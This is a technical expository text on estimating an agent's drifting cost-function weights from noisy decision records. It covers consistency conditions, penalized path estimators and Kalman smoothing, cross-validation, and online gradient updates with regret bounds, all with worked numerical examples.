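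That condition is identifiability, stated for a whole population of menus instead of a single one. Aswani and colleagues illustrate it with an agent who minimizes (x − θ)² subject to x ≤ 1, where θ lies between 0 and 2. If the agent chooses 1, θ can be anything from 1 to 2. If the agent instead minimizes (x − θ − u)² and the known input u is sometimes −1 or less, the cap doesn't bind in those periods, and θ can be recovered from the decision. Varied conditions therefore make consistency possible, but they don't guarantee it for every loss. For example, two of the methods fail for the agent with the cap of 10, even though that agent meets all the conditions.

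If the model is wrong, there are no true weights to converge to. A weaker goal is for predictions to become as good as the assumed form allows. This is proven for strictly convex costs. For other costs, including linear ones, the best prediction can jump as θ changes, and a weaker version is proven in which a prediction may be any decision within a fixed tolerance of the optimum.

Both results assume the same θ for the entire record, so applying them to drifting weights requires an added assumption that links the periods.

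### The cost of consistency

The consistent method is hard to compute. As a compromise, Dong and colleagues suggest minimizing the KKT residual on older data and using the result as a starting point for their own method, which measures error in decisions.

The grid search is practical only when few weights are unknown. Aswani and colleagues also offer a consistent algorithm that removes noise from the decisions before estimating θ. It replaces each recorded decision with a weighted average of decisions made under similar conditions, then fits θ to these averages by minimizing the suboptimality loss.

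Averaging works because it reduces noise's contribution to the loss. In the example with γ, averaging ten records at the same c cuts the error variance from 0.5 to 0.05, and the residual estimate tends to 1.96 instead of 1.67. But if the weights drift, decisions made under similar conditions may come from different weights, and averaging the decisions mixes those weights.

The guarantee for this method is weak. If one external condition varies, the proven upper bound on the error of the averaged decisions shrinks like n^(−1/18), where n is the number of decisions, so halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as much data. Actual performance is much better. In a simulation with one unknown weight and 1,000 decisions, the method's average error in the weight was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the KKT residual and 0.49 for the variational-inequality gap.

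The next table gives the grid search's average errors over 100 simulated records of each length. One agent has a linear cost and the other a quadratic cost. The errors in the recorded decisions have variance 1.

| Agent and number of decisions | Decision distance | KKT residual | Variational-inequality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 | 0.262 | 0.869 | 0.555 |
| Linear, 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.817 | 0.478 |
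| Quadratic, 30 | 0.248 | 0.228 | 0.705 |
| Quadratic, 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.296 |

The linear agent always chooses an extreme of the menu, where noise harms the convex methods most. However, the 0.001 in the table makes the result look slightly better than it is. The true weight in that test is 1, the largest value the search allows, so the estimate can't be too high. With the quadratic agent and only 30 decisions, the KKT residual does slightly better than the consistent method, so bias may be a smaller problem than random error when the record is short.

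Another test of the methods used one thermostat in a Berkeley office building. The model treats the thermostat's setting as a compromise between saving energy and keeping a comfortable temperature, which is assumed to rise with the temperature outside. After training on 1,000 settings, the grid search had a mean squared prediction error of 1.31 on 14,500 others, against about 2.2 for each convex method. These correspond to typical errors of 1.1 and 1.5 degrees Fahrenheit. Because the occupants' true weights are unknown, this tests only the predictions.

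### When mistakes carry information

An agent's own mistakes may help to reveal its weights, whereas recording errors can only obscure them. The agent who chose (4/3, 4/3) from the first menu, which left w₁ anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, might sometimes pick another corner, making mistakes that lose little value more often than mistakes that lose a lot. In the logit model, a standard choice in econometrics, the probability of each corner is proportional to exp(value/τ), where τ measures how error-prone the agent is.

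With w₁ = 0.6 and τ = 0.2, the agent picks (4/3, 4/3) about 63% of the time, (2, 0) about 32% and (0, 2) about 4%. With w₁ = 0.5, the two mistakes would be equally common. The ratio of (2, 0) choices to (0, 2) choices is exp((4w₁ − 2)/τ), and the frequency of correct choices determines τ, so a long record from this one menu determines w₁.

A clerk who writes down the wrong corner at random would provide no such information, because those mistakes don't depend on w₁. This is why the Bayesian model of Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi in which errors occur only in recording could not narrow the range inside a cone. However, the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption about how the agent errs. If the agent picks (2, 0) out of habit, the logit model will still estimate a higher weight on use 1.

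### Planning for the worst case

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues treat measurement error, imperfect optimization and a wrong model together as imperfect information. Their distributionally robust method finds the weights with the lowest worst-case loss across all probability distributions within a chosen distance of the recorded data. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the data points must move on average to turn one distribution into the other.

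If the chosen distance is large enough, the distribution that generates the data will probably be among those considered. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the expected loss for new data. With the suboptimality loss, the problem becomes a convex program or has a conservative convex approximation.

The guarantee covers loss on future records, which will contain the same kind of noise, but not the accuracy of the weights. In a simple version for the agent with γ = 2, where the worst case may shift the recorded amounts by up to 0.5 (root mean square), the estimate from the suboptimality loss drops from 1.83 to about 1.72, farther from the truth. This happens because a given shift adds more loss when γ is large, so protection against shifts favours a small γ. The lower estimate may be acceptable for predicting noisy decisions, but not for learning the preference.

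Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, describes a 2026 result by Fatemi and colleagues that bounds the generalization error of consistent estimators, meaning their error on new decisions. The result is for noiseless data, so it covers the risk of having too few decisions but not of having faulty ones.

### How far a small error can move the weights

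Consistency concerns long records. For a single period, Cha bounds the error in the weights by the size of the error in the optimality conditions. As in the rank condition, suppose that the gradient is linear in the weights, so the projected gradient at the recorded decision is

r(θ) = PAθ + Pb.

With a perfect record, r would be zero at the true weights θ_t. With an imperfect one, assume that its length there is at most δ, which Cha calls the perturbation. Subtracting the expression for the true weights from the one for a candidate θ gives

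PA(θ − θ_t) = r(θ) − r(θ_t).

Let σ be the smallest singular value of PA, the smallest factor by which multiplying by PA can scale the length of a vector. It is positive exactly when PA has full column rank. The left side is then at least σ‖θ − θ_t‖ long, and the right side is at most ‖r(θ)‖ + δ long. Therefore

‖θ − θ_t‖ ≤ (‖r(θ)‖ + δ)/σ.

If a candidate fits perfectly, the perturbation is 0.05 and σ is 0.1, the weights can be off by up to 0.5, with the largest error occurring only if the perturbation lies in the direction that PA shrinks most. When σ is small, a zero residual therefore gives little assurance that the weights are accurate.

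The bound shows why a change of menu can determine the weights in theory but hardly help in practice. For the planner, stacking the conditions for the budgets x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 10 and 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 13 gives a σ of about 0.24, so least squares can magnify errors about 4 times. If use 1 had become only 10% more expensive instead of twice as expensive, the rank condition would still hold, but σ would be about 0.03 and least squares could magnify errors about 31 times.

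Poor conditioning also creates false movement in the estimated weights. Cha notes that when the observer inverts each period separately, the path variation of the estimates can exceed the true V_T by the sum of these magnified errors. If the weights never change, δ is 0.05 and σ is 0.1, two successive estimates can still differ by 1, and over 100 periods the estimated path can have a variation of up to 99. This false movement goes back and forth, unlike the bias from a residual fit, so a penalty on changes between periods can reduce it.

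The bound is a worst case for a single decision, and Cha does not present it as a statistical result. It can't establish whether errors cancel over time. For the agent with γ = 2, suppose that c is 2 in two periods and the observer records 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1. Solving each period separately gives γ = 1.33 and γ = 4, which average 2.67. Minimizing the sum of the squared residuals gives 1.6. Each single-period estimate satisfies the bound, but their average is too high and the least-squares estimate is too low.

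### Cha's noise experiments

Cha tests how noise affects an estimator that updates the weights after each decision, using the two synthetic benchmarks described earlier. In one experiment the true weights stay constant and the errors in the recorded allocations have a standard deviation between 0 and 0.3. The table shows the mean squared error of the weights late in the run.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 5 uses, 2 constraints | 4 uses, 1 constraint |
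|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.257 | 1.654 |
| 0.05 | 0.405 | 1.835 |
| 0.10 | 0.308 | 1.418 |
| 0.30 | 0.262 | 1.460 |

The estimation error barely changes as noise increases, and in the second benchmark it is smaller with the most noise than with none. Even with perfect records, the estimates are still quite inaccurate late in the run, so most of the error probably comes from slow convergence or weak conditioning in the estimator rather than from noise. Cha does not present this weak effect of noise as a general law.

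Another experiment compares the squared length of the gradient before and after projection. The reported ratios are 0.59 to 0.60 in the first benchmark and 0.49 to 0.58 in the second, although some of them don't match the average lengths printed beside them. In the first benchmark, we should expect a ratio of 0.6 from pure noise, because noise of equal strength in all five directions keeps three-fifths of its squared length when the projection removes two of them.

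The same reasoning gives a ratio of 0.75 for the second benchmark, which has four uses and one constraint. The benchmark's lower ratios suggest that the raw gradient contains more than noise. Even at an exact optimum, it contains the multiplier term, which the projection removes completely. A shorter residual doesn't necessarily mean better weights, because the error also depends on σ.

When Cha varies drift and noise together, drift affects estimation error more than noise does over the tested grid. In runs without noise, raising the drift factor from 0.5 to 2 increases the average distance between estimated and true weights from 0.818 to 1.915 in the first benchmark and from 1.590 to 2.765 in the second. The accompanying table lists only noise-free runs, so the comparison with noise relies on heat maps and Cha's description. It also depends on the ranges chosen, because drift and noise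 are not measured in a common unit.

None of these experiments tests the bias in the example with γ. In both benchmarks, the weights enter the gradient through the fixed matrix −βG, and the recorded allocation enters through a separate term with a known coefficient. The noise therefore only adds a term to the projected gradient. This term averages zero and adds the same expected amount to every candidate's loss, as it did for least squares on decisions.

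The benchmarks mostly avoid the bias from constraints too. Cha's projector removes the capacity directions whether or not a constraint seems to bind, so it treats a record slightly below capacity the same as one at capacity. Ignoring slack wastes information when the records are exact, but protects against bias when they are noisy. In the first benchmark, Cha also moves records back onto the menu where necessary. This does no harm for the capacity limits, because it shifts records only along directions that the projector removes. A use that receives nothing would be different, because the main formulas leave out the constraints x ≥ 0. To test for bias, a benchmark would need either such uses or an unknown weight that multiplies the amounts.

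## Estimating the whole path of weights from a completed record

Once the record is complete, the observer can use decisions from before and after a period to estimate that period's weights. Fitting a single vector θ to all T periods can't show any change, while inverting each period separately treats every error as a change in the weights. Methods between these extremes estimate each period's weights from its own decisions and those of neighbouring periods.

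### Moving windows

The simplest compromise is to fit constant weights to a window of m consecutive decisions, shift the window by one period and repeat. If the menus within a window differ, the decisions together may also determine weights that no single decision determines.

Suppose a weight rises by 0.01 per period, and separate inversion estimates it with independent errors of standard deviation 0.2. The observer averages the latest m estimates. Their average age is (m − 1)/2 periods, so the result is too low by 0.005(m − 1) on average. The variance is 0.04/m, and the mean squared error is therefore

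0.000025(m − 1)² + 0.04/m.

| Window length | Bias | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.145 | 0.037 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.020 | 0.50 |

Ten periods is the best length here. If the drift were ten times slower, the best length would be about 43 periods. The observer rarely knows the speed of the drift in advance, and that speed may change during the record.

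*Smooth Online Parameter Estimation for time varying VAR models* (2021) describes this method for regression coefficients, along with a version in which older observations lose influence exponentially instead of dropping out all at once. In the example, the exponential version has the same root-mean-square error, 0.08, when each estimate counts 19% less than the one after it, which is about the best rate.

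With a completed record, the observer can also centre the window on the period of interest. During a steady rise, the later estimates in the window are too high by as much as the earlier ones are too low, so the bias disappears except near the ends of the record. The bias returns where the drift changes direction. If the weight switches from rising to falling at the same speed, a centred window underestimates the peak, and the best length there is 15 periods. After an abrupt jump, no window length is good, because every window that contains the jump mixes the old weights with the new.

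### Charging for movement

Instead of holding the weights constant within a window, the observer can give every period its own weights and penalize movement between neighbouring periods. Cha defines the path estimator as the solution of

minimize L₁(θ₁) + … + L_T(θ_T) + λ[d(θ₂, θ₁) + … + d(θ_T, θ_{T−1})].

L_t is the KKT residual for period t, and d measures how far the weights move. In this section, λ is the penalty coefficient on that movement, not a KKT multiplier. When λ = 0, each period's weights are estimated separately, and as λ grows, the path approaches a constant.

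Take two periods in which separate inversion gives 0.4 and 0.6 for some weight w. Let the loss in each period be the squared distance from that estimate, and let d be the squared movement. The observer then minimizes

(w₁ − 0.4)² + (w₂ − 0.6)² + λ(w₂ − w₁)².

By symmetry, the average of the two weights stays at 0.5, so only the gap g = w₂ − w₁ is left to choose. The total is (0.2 − g)²/2 + λg², which is smallest at g = 0.2/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 1 the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.067, and the estimates are 0.467 and 0.533.

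The squared penalty comes from Kalaba and Tesfatsion (1989), in *Time-Varying Linear Regression via Flexible Least Squares*, who applied it to regression coefficients. They traced a whole frontier of paths rather than choosing one value of λ. A path is on the frontier if no other path has both a smaller misfit and less movement. In the example, the frontier runs from a misfit of 0 and a squared movement of 0.04, through 0.009 and 0.004 at λ = 1, to 0.02 and 0 for constant weights. The misfit at the constant-weights end measures how much fit is lost by assuming that preferences never changed.

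Cha and colleagues propose the same penalty for an investor whose risk aversion drifts while the costs stay fixed. Their loss is the distance between observed and predicted portfolios. They note that a large enough penalty keeps the path stable, but it also removes real changes, so stability alone is no reason to trust the path. This is the two-level loss that is hard to minimize, and the penalty doesn't make it convex.

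### Gradual change and jumps

If d is the distance |w₂ − w₁|, the penalty equals λ times the path variation of the estimated weights. In the two-period example, this absolute penalty reduces the gap by λ until it reaches zero. With λ = 0.1 the estimates are 0.45 and 0.55, and with any λ of 0.2 or more both are 0.5.

The two penalties differ more for large changes. At λ = 1, the squared penalty reduces a gap of 3 to 1, while the absolute penalty reduces it to 2. When a weight moves in one direction by a given total, the squared penalty is much larger for a single jump than for several small steps, while the absolute penalty is the same for both.

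The next table shows both applied to ten periods in which the separate estimates jump once, from 0.4 to 0.6. The two values of λ are in different units, so only the shapes of the paths are comparable.

| Period | Separate estimate | Squared penalty, λ = 1 | Absolute penalty, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.402 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.403 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.408 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.421 | 0.42 |
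| 5 | 0.4 | 0.455 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.545 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.579 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.592 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.597 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.598 | 0.58 |

Under the squared penalty, less than half of the estimated change happens at the true date, and the estimated weight starts rising before then. An observer might therefore look too early for the cause of the change. The absolute penalty gets the date right but makes the jump a fifth too small.

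In *Generalized Kalman Smoothing*, Aravkin, Burke and colleagues (2016) simulated a motor that receives a random shock in about 1% of periods and tried to reconstruct the shocks from noisy readings of the shaft's angle. The squared-penalty method badly underestimated the largest shock, although no other linear method has a smaller mean squared error.

Estimates made with a weak squared penalty can follow jumps. Montana, Triantafyllopoulos and Tsagaris (2007), in *Flexible least squares for temporal data mining and statistical arbitrage*, simulated a regression coefficient that jumps by 4 at period 100 and changes abruptly again at period 201. With λ at about 0.02, the estimates followed both changes well. However, a penalty this weak also makes the estimates noisier when the coefficient is stable.

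The absolute penalty has the opposite fault, in that it can turn gradual drift into steps. Suppose a weight drifts upward and the separate estimates are 0.4, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.65. With λ = 0.1, the estimated path is 0.45, 0.525, 0.525 and 0.6, which is flat in the middle. On a long noisy record, the path can become a series of such steps, and the observer may mistake them for separate events.

With several weights, the observer also has to decide whether to assume that they jump together. A penalty on the length of the step, ‖θ_t − θ_{t−1}‖, tends to make all the weights change in the same few periods, which suits a change of management. A penalty on the sum of the absolute changes in the individual weights lets each one jump on its own dates, which is better for a new rule that affects a single goal.

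A single badly recorded decision can also look like a jump in the weights that reverses one period later. For such errors, Aravkin and colleagues recommend changing the loss rather than the movement penalty. Huber's loss, for example, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so one bad record changes the estimated path less than it would under a squared loss.

### The random-walk model

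The squared penalty has a statistical interpretation. Suppose that the weight follows a random walk, changing each period by an independent normal step with variance σ_u², and that the separate estimates have independent normal errors with variance σ_ε². Up to constants, −2 times the log of the probability of a path, given the estimates, is

Σ(ŵ_t − w_t)²/σ_ε² + Σ(w_t − w_{t−1})²/σ_u².

Multiplying by σ_ε² gives the penalized problem with

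λ = σ_ε²/σ_u².

The most probable path is therefore the penalized estimate. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions*, uses this equivalence to simplify the computation. He writes each period's coefficients as a starting value plus all the steps so far. Penalizing movement then means penalizing the squared steps, which is an ordinary ridge regression. A model with K coefficients and T periods has KT unknowns, but an equivalent form of the problem requires inverting only a T × T matrix.

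The Kalman smoother solves the same problem with two passes through the record. The forward pass combines each period's evidence with the estimate from the previous period. The backward pass then revises the estimates using later decisions. Because the penalty links each period only to its neighbours, the amount of computation grows in proportion to T.

For inverse optimization, the equivalence is exact if the gradient is linear in the weights and the loss is the squared projected gradient, because the residual P_tA_tθ_t + P_tb_t is then an ordinary regression error. Aravkin and colleagues show how to require the weights to be nonnegative or sum to one by adding convex constraints, but the simple two-pass formulas then no longer apply.

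The smoother also gives uncertainty bands. With λ = 1 and an error standard deviation of 0.2, the two-period estimates of 0.467 and 0.533 each have a standard error of about 0.16, and so does the rise of 0.067 between them. A 95% band for the rise runs from about −0.25 to 0.39, so these two decisions provide no evidence that the weight changed.

Longer records help more. If the random steps have a standard deviation of 0.01, then λ is 0.04/0.0001 = 400. Far from the ends of a long record, the standard error falls to about 0.03. In the last period it is about 0.04, because there are no later decisions to use.

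The accuracy of these bands depends on how well the random-walk model fits. Random steps of typical size 0.01 mostly cancel, moving the weight about 0.1 from its starting point in 100 periods, while a steady rise of 0.01 per period moves it by 1. If the weight rises steadily and the observer keeps λ = 400, the last estimate lags behind the true weight by about 0.2, more than four times its reported standard error. Penalizing changes in the path's slope instead of its steps avoids this lag, and Goulet Coulombe's method can do this with only a different summation matrix.

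Montana and colleagues prove that flexible least squares and the Kalman filter, which is the forward pass alone, give the same estimates even if the errors are not normal, as long as their means and variances are right. But smoothing can't remove a bias that neighbouring periods share. For example, if the loss makes every estimate too low when records are noisy, the smoothed path will also be too low, and its bands will be misleadingly narrow.

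Absolute penalties have a probability model too. In *A statistical and computational theory for robust and sparse Kalman smoothing* (2011), Aravkin, Burke and Pillonetto work out when such penalties are the negative logs of probability densities. The absolute penalty corresponds to steps from a Laplace distribution, which produces more very small and very large steps than a normal distribution with the same variance. The computation still grows only in proportion to the length of the record. But the most probable path may now differ from the average one, so the bands require a separate calculation.

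### Choosing the penalty

The fit to the observed decisions can't determine λ, because a smaller λ never makes the fit worse. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated coefficient that changes over time. With almost no penalty, the model explains 99.5% of the variance, mostly by fitting noise. With constant coefficients, it explains 66.9%. With the penalty chosen by cross-validation, it explains 69.6%, and the estimated path follows the true one using the equivalent of about 14 free parameters out of a possible 499.

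Cross-validation means judging λ by decisions left out of the estimation. The observer can proceed as follows:

1. Leave out every fifth decision and estimate the path from the others for several values of λ. The penalty fills in the weights for the missing periods.
2. Solve the forward problem for each missing period under those weights and compare the predicted allocation with the recorded one.
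3. Repeat until each decision has been left out once, and keep the λ with the smallest total error.

Montana and colleagues found that a closer fit to real data can come with worse predictions. They modelled the daily returns of S&P 500 futures with coefficients on 432 stocks. When they weakened the penalty on coefficient movement from about 99 to about 0.01, the squared error within the sample fell from 0.019 to 0.000, but the error on new data rose from 2.311 to 2.338. When they replaced the stocks with three summary series, the same change in the penalty lowered the error on new data from 2.328 to 2.205. The best amount of movement thus depends on the number of coefficients.

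Cross-validation can still choose too small a λ when a recording error lasts several periods, because a left-out decision shares the error with its neighbours and a path that follows the error predicts that decision well. Leaving out blocks of consecutive decisions reduces the problem. If the observer wants to predict future choices, it makes more sense to hold out the end of the record, since filling a gap between two known periods is easier than forecasting.

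Using a single λ also means assuming that every weight drifts at the same speed. Goulet Coulombe relaxes this assumption with a second ridge regression that uses a separate step variance for each coefficient, and with an extension that keeps some coefficients constant.

### What the penalty fills in

Cha proves that the path problem has a solution if the set of allowed weights is closed and bounded and the loss is lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a limit point is never above the limit of the values leading up to it. Without bounds on the weights, the total being minimized could keep falling as some weight grew and never reach a minimum. If the cost has no known term, the observer must also normalize the weights in every period so that they can't all be zero.

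The solution need not be unique. Suppose a weight is known to be 0.4 in period 1 and 0.6 in period 3, and the decision in period 2 is consistent with any value of it. Every period 2 value from 0.4 to 0.6 then gives the same total absolute movement. The squared penalty selects 0.5, but no observed decision favors 0.5 over the other values in that range.

Even with squared movement, the path is not unique if some direction of the weights cannot be identified from any period's data. When the loss is the squared projected gradients, any two solutions must have identical steps, so they can differ only by a constant vector d with P_tA_td = 0 in every period. The path is therefore unique exactly when the matrix formed by stacking all the P_tA_t has full column rank, which is also the condition for constant weights to be unique. For the planner, this condition fails if the same plain budget is the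 only binding constraint in every period.

Suppose this planner has a large budget in periods 1 and 5 and a budget of 10 in between. The allocations are (6, 5, 2) in period 1, (5, 4, 1) in periods 2 to 4, and (10, 9, 6) in period 5. The large budgets reveal the weights fully, so we know that each weight rose by 4 between periods 1 and 5. Among the paths that fit exactly, the one with the least squared movement raises every weight by 1 per period. But the planner would have made the same choices if all the weights had jumped by 4 in period 2, or in period 5, so the gradual rise in the estimate is not evidence that the weights changed gradually. Cross-validation on the middle periods can't distinguish these paths, because they all predict (5, 4, 1) there.

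A milder case arises when the decisions reveal a direction only weakly. If an error of 1 in a weight changes the projected gradient by only σ = 0.1, its squared loss is multiplied by 0.01, and λ = 1 acts on that weight like λ = 100. In the two-period example, the gap of 0.2 would shrink to 0.001. Such heavy smoothing is reasonable because the separate estimates of the weight are also much noisier. But a flat line for that weight mostly reflects the penalty, and is not the evidence of stability that it would be for a well-revealed weight.

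### Cha's comparison of three estimators

Cha compares a "trajectory-coupled" estimator with separate inversion of each period and with a single fixed weight vector on the two synthetic benchmarks, under drift, noise and one abrupt shock. Cha's description of the computations indicates that the coupled estimator was the online algorithm, which takes one step after each decision and never revises earlier estimates, although the name suggests the penalized path. The comparison therefore tests sharing information between periods in general, but not the path penalty itself.

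In the table, tracking error is the average distance between estimated and true weights. Decision regret is the total loss from acting on the estimated weights instead of the true ones, and the next column shows this loss for only a fixed window after the shock. The movement ratio is the path variation of the estimates divided by that of the true weights.

| Benchmark and estimator | Tracking error | Decision regret | Regret after the shock | Movement ratio |
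|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 uses, 2 constraints: coupled | 1.32 | 1,215 | 197 | 0.96 |
| 5 uses, 2 constraints: separate | 1.30 | 1,917 | 263 | 57.91 |
| 5 uses, 2 constraints: fixed | 1.78 | 2,480 | 335 | 0 |
| 4 uses, 1 constraint: coupled | 2.51 | 2,503 | 594 | 0.64 |
| 4 uses, 1 constraint: separate | 3.08 | 2,998 | 704 | 94.86 |
| 4 uses, 1 constraint: fixed | 3.17 | 3,447 | 708 | 0 |

The movement ratios differ most clearly, with a reported p-value below 10⁻⁶. The fixed vector's ratios are zero by construction, and noise alone would produce the huge ratios for separate inversion. In the window example, where the true weight moves by 0.01 per period, successive separate estimates differ by about 0.23 on average, a ratio of 23. Averaging over ten periods lowers the ratio to about 2.4.

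An estimated path can have a ratio near 1 and still be wrong, since weights can move by the correct amount in the wrong direction. Tracking error measures accuracy more directly. By that measure, separate inversion is slightly more accurate than the coupled estimator in the first benchmark, and Cha reports that not all of the differences in tracking error between the methods were significant.

Yet separate inversion has 58% more decision regret in that benchmark, possibly because regret grows roughly with the square of the error when the cost function is quadratic. Two errors of 1 then produce less total regret than one error of 2 and one of 0, although the average error is the same. An observer who will act on the estimates may therefore benefit more from avoiding occasional large errors than from a low average error.

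None of the three estimators recovers the weights well in the second benchmark. All three weights lie between 0 and 2, so guessing 1 for each gives an error of at most √3, or about 1.73. Each estimator's average error is larger than that.

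## Updating the estimate as each decision arrives

An observer who wants to predict next week's allocation needs an estimate before the record ends. Solving the path problem again after every decision would provide one, but the problem grows with the record. Online methods instead adjust the estimate once per decision. This takes much less computation, and many of these methods have a bound on total error that holds without assuming a probability model of the decisions.

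### One gradient step per decision

Cha's algorithm uses the squared projected gradient as its loss. The observer starts with any allowed estimate θ̂₁ and repeats four steps:

1. Record the new decision x̂_t and its menu, and form the projector P_t.
2. Write down the loss ℓ_t(θ) = ‖P_t∇c_t(x̂_t; θ)‖².
3. Find the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the current estimate θ̂_t, and call it g_t. If ∇c_t = A_tθ + b_t, then g_t = 2(P_tA_t)ᵀ(P_tA_tθ̂_t + P_tb_t).
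4. Set θ̂_{t+1} = Π(θ̂_t − η_tg_t), where η_t is the step size and Π moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest allowed one.

Suppose the current estimate for the planner with a budget of 10 is (6, 6, 1) when the allocation (5, 4, 1) arrives. The projected gradient is (0, −1, 1), so g_t is (0, 2, −2). A step size of 0.25 gives the new estimate (6, 5.5, 1.5) and cuts the loss from 2 to 0.5. If the planner keeps choosing the same allocation, the estimates approach the true weights, (6, 5, 2), but only because the first estimate had the right sum. The steps never change the sum of the weights, so the estimates of an observer who starts from (7, 7, 2) approach (7, 6, 3).

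Gradient descent is a special case of mirror descent, in which the observer chooses θ̂_{t+1} to minimize

g_t·θ + D_ψ(θ, θ̂_t)/η_t.

Here D_ψ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of separation built from a convex function ψ. When D_ψ is half the squared distance, the update is the gradient step above, which Cha uses in the experiments. For positive weights that sum to one, relative entropy is a common choice. The observer then multiplies each weight by exp(−η_tg_{t,i}) and rescales them all to sum to one.

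Suppose the observer's estimate of the weights is (0.8, 0.2) when the agent chooses (4/3, 4/3) from the first menu. Two constraints bind at that corner, so the projected gradient is zero for all weights and gives no direction for the update. The suboptimality loss does give a direction, because its slope is the predicted choice, (2, 0), minus the actual one, or (2/3, −4/3). With a step size of 0.5, the new estimate is about (0.60, 0.40), which makes the agent's choice optimal.

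### The implicit update

Dong and colleagues measure the error in decisions instead. Their new estimate solves

minimize ½‖θ − θ̂_t‖² + η_t · (squared decision distance of θ in period t).

The first term keeps the new estimate close to the previous one, and the second, the loss, is smaller when the new estimate predicts the new decision better. If the previous estimate predicts the decision perfectly, it stays unchanged. The update is implicit because the loss depends on the new estimate, which usually has no explicit formula.

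For the planner, the decision distance and the projected-gradient loss coincide for weights between (6, 6, 1) and (6, 5, 2), so we can compare the two update rules directly. A gradient step multiplies the visible part of the error by 1 − 2η, while the implicit update divides it by 1 + 2η. With η = 0.25, the gradient step is faster, leaving half the error instead of two-thirds. With η = 1, gradient steps alternate between (6, 6, 1) and (6, 4, 3) forever, while the implicit update leaves a third of the error and never overshoots here at any step size.

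This stability has a computational price, because each update solves the two-level problem again, though for one decision instead of N.

Dong and colleagues simulated a consumer who spends a budget of 40 on ten products at changing prices. They added errors of up to 0.25 to each recorded amount and estimated ten fixed weights over 1,000 periods. The average loss approached 0.208, the total variance of the recording errors, so errors in the estimated weights can have contributed little to it by then. They report that fitting even ten decisions at once was impractical. Starting from a KKT fit to 100 decisions improved the early estimates but made little difference in the long run.

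They also prove that the method's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most a constant times √T. The proof requires a strongly convex forward problem. It also requires the decision under the average of two weight vectors to be very close to the average of the two decisions, which makes the loss convex. The planner does not meet this second condition. With weights (6, 5, θ₃), use 3 gets nothing until θ₃ passes 0.5, and its share then rises steadily. Two weight vectors equally far on either side of that point therefore violate the condition by a wide margin.

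### Static and dynamic regret

The difference between the observer's total loss and that of the best fixed weights in hindsight is the static regret. To bound it for gradient descent, suppose that the losses are convex, that no gradient is longer than G, and that the allowed weights form a convex set of diameter D. For any fixed θ in that set, a gradient step gives

‖θ̂_{t+1} − θ‖² ≤ ‖θ̂_t − θ‖² − 2η_t g_t·(θ̂_t − θ) + η_t²G².

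The inequality holds because moving a point to the nearest allowed one can't take it farther from θ. By convexity, g_t·(θ̂_t − θ) is at least ℓ_t(θ̂_t) − ℓ_t(θ). Rearranging, we get

ℓ_t(θ̂_t) − ℓ_t(θ) ≤ (‖θ̂_t − θ‖² − ‖θ̂_{t+1} − θ‖²)/(2η_t) + η_tG²/2.

When we add this up over T periods, most of the squared distances cancel. If the steps never grow, what remains is at most

D²/(2η_T) + (G²/2)(η₁ + … + η_T).

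Cha uses η_t = η₀/√t, whose sum is at most 2η₀√T. The static regret is therefore at most (D²/(2η₀) + G²η₀)√T, or √2·GD√T with the best η₀. The average regret per period shrinks like 1/√T.

Dynamic regret replaces the fixed θ with a path θ₁, …, θ_T. The squared distances no longer cancel exactly, because the comparison point moves after each step. A move of length m changes a squared distance by at most 2Dm, so the moves add at most DV_T/η_T in total. With Cha's step sizes, the bound becomes

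(D²/(2η₀) + DV_T/η₀ + G²η₀)√T,

which is of order √T(1 + V_T).

This bound is informative only when the weights drift slowly. In Cha's simulation design, the true weights move by an amount of order 1/√T per period, so V_T can grow like √T and the bound like T. Regret cannot exceed GDT, because each period adds at most GD. For example, if G = D = 1, T = 10,000 and V_T = 100, the bound is about 14,300 with the η₀ that is best for fixed weights, while the largest possible regret is 10,000.

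The same argument gives a sharper rate if the step size suits the drift. With a constant step η, the bound is

D²/(2η) + DV_T/η + ηG²T/2.

It is smallest at η = √(D² + 2DV_T)/(G√T), where it equals

G√(T(D² + 2DV_T)).

The sharper bound is of order √(T(1 + V_T)), the familiar rate in online convex optimization, and is about 1,420 in the example. When V_T grows like √T, the bound grows like T^(3/4), so the average regret still goes to zero.

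### Choosing steps when the weights drift

Cha's shrinking steps can also reach the sharper rate, within a factor of √2, if η₀ grows with √V_T. But no fixed η₀ suits every horizon when drift persists. If the weights move by v in every period, the best constant step settles near √(2Dv)/G, however long the record is. To keep η₀/√t from falling below that level, the observer would have to raise η₀ in proportion to √T.

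Suppose separate inversion gives a noisy estimate of one weight each period, and the observer moves a running estimate a fraction k of the way toward it. With a constant k, the running estimate is the exponentially weighted average from the previous section. If the weight rises by 0.01 per period, the running estimate lags it by 0.01/k just before each update, or about 0.05 with k = 0.19. With k = 1/√t, the lag grows to about 0.1 after 100 periods and 1 after 10,000. After a jump in the weight, the constant k removes 90% of the gap in 11 periods, while the shrinking k would need about 230 if the jump came in period 10,000.

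The disadvantage of a constant step is that the estimate never settles, even if the weights do. Restarts are a compromise. Every m periods, the observer keeps the current estimate but resets the step size to its initial value. Applying the dynamic bound to each block and adding up gives at most

√2·G(DT/√m + V_T√m).

The best block length is m = DT/V_T, which is 100 periods in the example. The bound is then about 2,830, twice the bound for the best constant step but of the same order.

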